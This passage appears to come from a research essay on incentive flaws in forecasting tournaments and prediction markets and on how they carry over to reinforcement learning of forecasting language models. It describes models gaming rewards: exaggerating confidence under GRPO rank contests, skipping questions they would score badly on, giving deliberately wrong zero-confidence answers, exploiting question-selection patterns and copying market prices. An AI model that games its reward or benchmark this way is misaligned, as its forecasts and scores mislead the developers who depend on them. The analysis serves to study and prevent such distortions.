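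The record is less clear for Good Judgment Open, whose scoring could reward reporting 74% for an event with a 10% chance. Sempere and Lawsen examined a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office before April 23, 2021. The consensus started too high, which is what the flawed score rewards. They doubt that anyone did this deliberately. Forecasters may have adjusted to their scores as feedback, or people whose habits happened to suit the score may have risen in the rankings. We can't distinguish these explanations from an ordinary mistake using one question, since nobody recorded what the forecasters believed.

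The US intelligence community's tournament that made superforecasters famous had the same flaw. The company Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the problem to the organisers during the tournament, and that other participants had voted against fixing it. The flaw could affect one of the tournament's best-known findings, that moving a group's average forecast towards 0% or 100% makes it more accurate. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and can't happen afterwards. Under the flawed score, reporting 75% at the start gives an expected penalty of 0.150, compared with 0.168 for reporting 60%. Researchers who tuned their averaging methods to that score could have exploited this without noticing. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small. They put the possible advantage at 10% to 20%, while the superforecasters' median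 forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team's.

Question selection and copying distort the rankings even when every report is honest. Metaculus forecasters gained points by answering more questions. One of the paper's two authors, then a top-50 forecaster on the site, estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median on every question. At least one of the site's top ten forecasters had done worse than the community's forecast on a typical question. This is evidence that the ranking rewarded volume, but not that the forecaster copied anyone.

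A forecaster who is scored relative to others could also open extra accounts and use them to make terrible forecasts on the same questions. This would raise the main account's score without making its forecasts more accurate. Sempere and Lawsen present this as a possibility and don't report a case.

Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. Nine of Metaculus's top ten forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered, and three of them on less than 6%. After a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize attracted few forecasts in its first round, the organisers began to require at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster said prizes had led to fewer comments because it was "better for me not to share". That statement is evidence of withholding, but the low comment rates could also reflect the time it takes to write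 comments. Ban derives a similar incentive to stay silent in markets but doesn't measure how traders behave.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying each forecaster partly for the accuracy of the group's combined forecast, so that sharing a useful fact raises the forecaster's own payment. This works only if the payment is the score itself, which means the organiser can't set the total budget in advance. If the scores instead decide how to split a fixed prize, helping a rival again reduces the forecaster's own share.

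Forecasts can influence the events they predict, a problem known as performative prediction. For example, different forecasts about an Ebola outbreak could provoke different responses, and the most accurate forecast might not be the one that leads to the fewest deaths. This example is conceptual and isn't based on data.

### Attempts to move market prices

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the forecast. Someone who wants the forecast to be high, such as a candidate hoping to look like a winner, can raise the price by buying shares and accepting the expected loss. Many economists have argued that this achieves little, because other traders will profit by selling shares until the price comes back down.

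Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 markets on the site Manifold. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In one group they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought "no" shares until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. This created a gap of 10 points between the first two groups, and they tracked how much of it remained:

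| Time after the trade | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders partly reversed the effect, mostly in the first week, but more than half of it remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to traders treating the price as information. If the market price is 55%, someone who would have guessed 50% may conclude that others know something they don't. Prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders or more activity, and where the forecasting site Metaculus had a forecast for the same question, since traders could then check the price against another source.

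The experiment is strong evidence about small markets. Random assignment rules out news about the events as an explanation for the gap. But the average market had only 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth $2. A large market would cost far more to move. Traders could use their winnings only for donations to charity, though results were broadly similar in a follow-up with a currency they could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest that the effects of their trades may have lasted because the trades were small enough to look plausible, and that a much bigger jump might not persuade anyone.

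Manipulation on this scale wouldn't show up in a good accuracy record. Moving an accurate price by 5 points raises its expected halved Brier penalty by only 0.0025. Manifold's prices were well calibrated shortly before the experiment began, and pushes of this size in a few markets would hardly have changed their overall calibration. But a 5-point push could still matter to someone who acts when a probability passes 50%.

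In earlier field trades, the effects had mostly disappeared. In a 1998 study that Rasooly and Rozzi describe, Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Bettors at a racetrack see similar races every day, so they may have firmer views about what the odds should be. Rhode and Strumpf made 15 trades in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election and didn't find the lasting effects that Rasooly and Rozzi did. With so few trades, their test for long-run effects was much weaker, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

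In laboratory markets, such as those of Hanson, Oprea and Porter in 2006, the experimenter decides what each trader knows, and so can work out what the price should be and how far a manipulator has moved it. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that these markets usually involve students betting on abstract quantities, such as the number of balls in an urn. Most studies also run only a few markets, which makes it hard to tell which kinds are easier to manipulate.

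Historical cases have the opposite weakness. Rhode and Strumpf documented attempts to manipulate American election markets in the early 20th century, and other researchers studied an attempt during Berlin's 1999 state election. These studies show that people do try to manipulate real markets, but it is hard to tell whether the attempts worked because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been.

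A manipulator can also plant false evidence instead of trading against the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen recount two cases from 2017 on the betting site PredictIt. In the first, an unknown organisation called Delphi Analytica released a poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Michigan's senator, Debbie Stabenow, by 30% to 26%. The next day, the price of a share in Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending at 70. Anyone who had bet against Stabenow beforehand could have sold at a profit. The organisation denied trying to move the market, and a political scientist who investigated thought the main motive was probably to fool the press. In the second case, a supposed pollster called CSP Polling kept releasing polls even after journalists had exposed it as a fake.

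False polls change what traders believe about the outcome, but voters still decide it. Some platforms let traders decide the answer themselves. On Manifold, users write most of the questions and also decide how they resolve, so a person can hold shares in a question and then choose the answer that determines their value. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment tested whether a trade could move a price and included only questions about external events, so it doesn't show how often users abuse this power.

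## How far the tournament evidence carries over to reinforcement learning

Tournament entrants have a reason to misreport when something other than their own score decides their reward, and this can distort their forecasts even if they don't notice it. Sempere and Lawsen describe three ways this can happen: some people exploit the incentive deliberately, people whose habits happen to suit it rise to the top, and people who treat their scores as feedback adjust to it. Reinforcement learning works through feedback, and developers add selection when they keep the best-scoring version of a model. A flawed incentive can therefore change a model that doesn't understand it, provided the training run contains the flaw.

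### Comparing replies within a group

GRPO resembles a tournament in that it reinforces the replies that score above their group's average. Turtel and colleagues compared about 51,000 forecasts this way in each run. But if the trainer scores each forecast on its own, the forecasts don't compete, because subtracting the average doesn't change which report training favours.

The ELF lottery gives human forecasters an incentive to report honestly, and an entrant's chance of winning also depends on their score minus the average score of the others. If GRPO skips dividing by the standard deviation, it credits each reply with its reward minus the average reward of the others, up to a constant factor. Tournaments distort the incentive to report honestly when they convert scores into ranks.

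### A reward for the closest forecast

Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance and the trainer samples two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares the halved Brier score with a reward of 1 for whichever forecast is closer to the outcome.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Brier reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
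| "Closest wins" reward for 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| "Closest wins" reward for 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

After the trainer subtracts the group average, the 0.9 reply has an average advantage of −0.02 under the Brier reward and +0.20 under the contest. The contest would also favour 0.95 over 0.9. Whenever "yes" is more likely than "no", the higher of two reports wins more often, so training pushes the model's reports up to 1. Reports can escalate in the same way between two tournament entrants, but here one model produces both forecasts and doesn't have to anticipate one when making the other. The average reward stays at 0.5 throughout because each group has one winner and one loser, so a developer monitoring it would see no change.

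Larger groups behave differently. When eight replies compete for one prize, the highest or lowest report always wins. If the event's true probability is 0.7, the highest report wins 70% of the time and the lowest wins 30%. Reports in between never win, so training makes both extremes more common. If tied replies share the prize, the pressures toward the two extremes balance when about 72% of replies give the event a probability of 1 and 28% give it a probability of 0.

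Standard GRPO with two replies turns every strictly proper score into a contest for rank, because dividing by the spread of the scores preserves only which reply scored better. The harm from rank prizes can therefore be derived mathematically for any trainer that rewards rank.

There is also one direct test, reported in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two small models each make two different forecasts for each of 9,427 Polymarket questions, and ranked the two forecasts by closeness to the outcome. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred reply in each pair. On 2,300 later questions, the halved Brier penalty fell from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 14B and from 0.212 to 0.197 for a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1. In control runs that ranked the forecasts at random, the penalties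 were 0.214 for Phi-4 and 0.212 for DeepSeek-R1.

A contest for the closest forecast can improve accuracy, but the errors also changed in a way that is consistent with some exaggeration. For the DeepSeek model, the share of forecasts with a penalty below 0.05 rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, while the share with a penalty above 0.5, meaning forecasts more than 70 percentage points off, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Better information would explain the rise in small penalties but not the rise in large ones. The paper reports no calibration figures, which could show whether the model exaggerates. The design also limited how far training could push forecasts towards certainty. The untrained model produced all the pairs before training began, so once the model had learned to forecast 0.9, its forecasts were never compared with new samples of 0.95.

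### When a reward depends on the other samples

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what group comparison does to any reward that depends on the other replies and treats them all alike. For a reply y in a group of K, let own(y) be the reward it can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward that the other K − 1 replies can expect when y is in the group. They prove that the average update credits the reply with

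own(y) + α · ext(y),

up to a constant factor. Maximizing the group's average reward requires α = 1. The basic REINFORCE method, which subtracts nothing that depends on the group, has α = 0. GRPO without the division by spread has α = −1/(K − 1).

The minus sign appears because a reply that helps the others raises the average that the trainer subtracts from that reply's reward. GRPO therefore trains the model as if each reply's payoff were its own reward minus the average reward of the others. These payoffs sum to zero, so a reply can gain by lowering the others' rewards. When the trainer scores each forecast independently of the others, ext(y) is the same for every reply, so the value of α makes no difference.

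For example, GRPO gives too little weight to a bonus for replies that differ from each other. With two replies, either both get the bonus or neither does, so subtracting the average cancels it. With K replies, GRPO keeps a fraction (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the bonus's proper weight, which is a third for four replies and always less than half.

Gao and colleagues checked this on Qwen3.5-9B. The model answered each question with one of four letters, so they could read its exact probabilities. The letters were worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 points, and each reply earned a bonus equal to the share of the other replies in its group that gave a different letter. The table shows the model's probabilities for the four letters after 500 steps. Team-GRPO is their proposed correction.

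| Method | Replies per group | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 0.875, 0.125, 0, 0 | 0.878, 0.122, 0, 0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 0.792, 0.208, 0, 0 | 0.797, 0.203, 0, 0 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 0.537, 0.287, 0.138, 0.037 | 0.541, 0.285, 0.136, 0.038 |

The last row's prediction is the distribution that maximizes the reward. In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the four probabilities differed from it by at most 0.018 in total.

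Their second test is closer to forecasting. The model answered survey questions as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and its answers were supposed to follow that country's distribution of answers, t. Each reply earned twice the share of people who gave that answer, minus the share of its groupmates that gave the same answer. If the model gives answer i with probability πᵢ, its average reward is

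2Σtᵢπᵢ − Σπᵢ².

Apart from a constant, this is the expected full Brier score of a forecaster who believes t and reports π. GRPO with two replies removes the second term and leaves the linear score, which is improper and favours always giving the most common answer. By their formula, if the true distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), GRPO would train the model towards (1, 0, 0) with two replies, (0.8, 0.2, 0) with four and about (0.72, 0.26, 0.02) with eight.

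On 510 new questions, the untrained model's squared distance from the human answers was 0.197. GRPO with two replies raised it to 0.491, and the trained model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 97% of test items. The distance was 0.179 after GRPO with eight replies, 0.131 after REINFORCE, and 0.081 after Team-GRPO with two replies or 0.077 with eight.

Team-GRPO credits each reply with what it adds to the group. If R is the total reward of a set of replies, reply k's advantage is

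R(whole group) − K/(K − 1) · R(group without reply k).

The second term doesn't depend on reply k, so subtracting it reduces noise without reversing any incentive. When rewards are based on comparing pairs of replies, the trainer can reuse the comparisons it has already made. If there are only two replies, removing one leaves no pair to compare, so Gao and colleagues estimate the second term partly from other questions in the batch.

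The experiments tested diversity and distribution matching, and did not train a model to state probabilities of future events. The survey result applies most directly to a system that takes its probability from the share of "yes" answers among its samples. It doesn't cast doubt on a Brier reward for each written forecast, since that reward doesn't depend on the rest of the group.

Team-GRPO also doesn't fix the contest for the closest forecast. The rewards in each group always add up to the same total, which no change to the model can raise, so on average the model would learn nothing. GRPO instead multiplies the contest's effect by K/(K − 1), which doubles it for two replies. Gao and colleagues call this amplification harmless on its own, in a comparison that includes a method for ranking generated images. An image that wins more comparisons is probably better, but the forecast closest to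 a single outcome often isn't the best forecast. Scoring each forecast separately avoids this problem.

### Choosing the model with the best score

A developer who saves many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best is running a tournament, even if every training reward was proper. The 20 forecasters in the earlier example, each off by 0.1 on 100 even-odds questions, could be saved versions of one model. The best scorer among them will have an average halved Brier penalty of about 0.241, which is better than the perfect forecaster's 0.25. With 1,000 questions, the best scorer will average about 0.254, and the perfect forecaster will usually win.

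Published rankings can depend on much smaller gaps. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions finished first with a score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1 on near-even questions, it takes about 10,000 questions to distinguish a lead of 0.002 in the halved Brier penalty from luck. The evidence that training helped is stronger than the evidence that the model deserved first place, because training reduced calibration error by 30% to 40% in every variant the researchers compared.

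More questions don't always help, because many can depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system forecasting, in September 2024, political events for 2025. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible winners of the US presidential election, while a gambler picks one and makes every forecast as if that candidate were certain to win.

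The paper illustrates this with coins that all have a 2/3 chance of heads or all have a 1/3 chance, with each case equally likely. The honest forecast for any single coin is a 1/2 chance of heads, which has an average logarithmic score of −0.69. A forecaster who always says 2/3 averages −0.64 in the first case and −0.87 in the second, and one who always says 1/3 gets the reverse. Both do worse than the honest forecaster when averaged over the two cases, but in each case one of them does better, and this becomes more certain as coins are added.

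This derivation applies to language models as much as to people, but Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble in this way, partly because their forecasts on related questions aren't very consistent. Even without a deliberate strategy, if a developer tests many models with different political biases, the winner may be the one whose bias matched the election result. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several periods that don't depend on the same major events.

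Selection doesn't always favour exaggeration. In the gene experiment, choosing by validation reward would have avoided the most overconfident versions trained with standard GRPO. A developer can also combine several models instead of picking one, using weights based on a strictly proper score, as Roughgarden and Schrijvers recommend for human experts.

### Question selection, resolution and collusion

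In ordinary forecast training, the trainer supplies every question and scores unreadable replies poorly, so the model can't improve its average by skipping hard questions. But when the model also chooses the answer that its confidence refers to, it can pick one whose correctness is easy to predict. Tan and colleagues' models learned to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, much as people pick easy questions.

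Benchmarks can also reward models for skipping questions on which they would score badly. Submission rates in *Do Your Own Research* ranged from 94% to 100%. If a model with an average penalty of 0.25 skips the 6% of questions on which it would have averaged 0.40, its average falls to 0.24 unless the grader assigns scores to the skipped questions.

Trainers also select questions, and a model can learn the patterns in their choices. Paleka and colleagues trained a small classifier from 2021 on questions that another team had generated from news articles. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time without reading any news. The grading date can also reveal an answer. If a model knows that someone in 2025 is grading the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", it can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A proper score still rewards honest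 probabilities on such questions, but those probabilities describe the dataset and may be wrong elsewhere.

A model that produces its own labels has the same power as a forecaster who can resolve their own question. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, such a model learned to give the same answer to almost every question. When questions concern real events, the more common risk is that the model finds the answer by searching. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trained its model only on questions that resolved after the model had finished working on them.

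Some trainers replace the outcome with a market price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning from the prices of high-volume markets than from final outcomes, which are noisy. For an event with a 0.7 chance, a price 5 percentage points off is as accurate as the average of 84 outcomes. But a bias shared by many prices does not average out over many events the way errors in outcomes do. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists herding and participants' errors among the possible causes of such bias.

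When a proper scoring rule uses a market price as the label, it rewards a model for predicting that price. Rasooly and Rozzi found that small trades can move prices on Manifold for weeks. Their finding applies to reinforcement learning by inference, because anyone who moves the price also changes the label used to score the model. Large markets are harder to move. If the model can look up the current price, it can also earn a near-perfect reward by copying it.

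Resolvers also make accidental mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the report with the best expected score for an event with a 1% chance is about 6%.

Only some forms of collusion carry over from tournaments to reinforcement learning. Majority-vote training has already produced uninformative agreement among samples from one model. Scoring replies against outside outcomes removes the benefit of agreeing, because agreement can't improve their scores. Sham accounts have no useful counterpart when the trainer scores each forecast separately, since bad forecasts elsewhere in the group don't change which report training favours on average. When rewards depend on the rest of the group, however, GRPO does reinforce replies that lower the others' rewards. Hiding information from competitors remains only an analogy,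 because the model normally generates each reply in a GRPO group without access to the others, so there is nothing to withhold.

### How trained models differ from tournament entrants

Some human strategies, such as Landgraf's and MacKay's, depend on knowing the competition. A model in ordinary training sees no standings, so it can't learn those strategies. The race to certainty doesn't require that knowledge, so it can still happen.

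Training also uses far more questions than a tournament, but the extra questions don't weaken the incentive to distort forecasts if the closest forecast on each question earns a reward. Training on 6,400 questions then amounts to running 6,400 one-question tournaments. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, the incentive to distort one forecast was much weaker once a tournament had about ten questions, because a tournament adds up the scores before it awards a prize.

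Training can reinforce only what the model happens to sample, whereas a person can think of a trick without having tried it. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger had to drop 373 of their 9,800 training questions because the model kept giving the same number. This reliance on sampling makes a model less likely to discover an elaborate scheme, but a few samples slightly above the honest report are enough to start gradual exaggeration.

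Designers also have more control over training than over a tournament, where participants may vote to keep a known flaw. A designer can change the reward and rerun the experiment, or test the reward on artificial questions with known probabilities, as Bereket and Leskovec did. But a designer who keeps revising the reward until a benchmark score improves is again selecting by best score.

The best argument for using the human evidence is that the same mathematical errors appear in both settings. Good Judgment Open's scoring and standard GRPO both weight a score by a factor that depends on the outcome. Anyone who had studied this error in Good Judgment Open's scoring would have had good reason to look for it in GRPO. However, human forecasters also have norms that a reward formula lacks. Sempere and Lawsen note that the communities on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open disapprove of gaining accuracy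 in ways that disadvantage others.

However, tournaments are a poor guide to how large the effects will be. Much of the human evidence shows that an incentive exists but not that anyone acted on it, whereas standard GRPO pushed every forecast in the artificial experiment to an extreme. Sempere and Lawsen also note that forecasting platforms only offer incentives to people who already have their own aims, rather than training them from scratch. I would therefore use the human record to decide what to test in a training run, but not to predict the result.

 

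To measure the reward's effect on calibration directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions, one rewarded by each forecast's own Brier score and the other by a prize for the closest forecast. The two studies led by Turtel each used a different one of these rewards, but they also differed in their models, questions and training algorithms.
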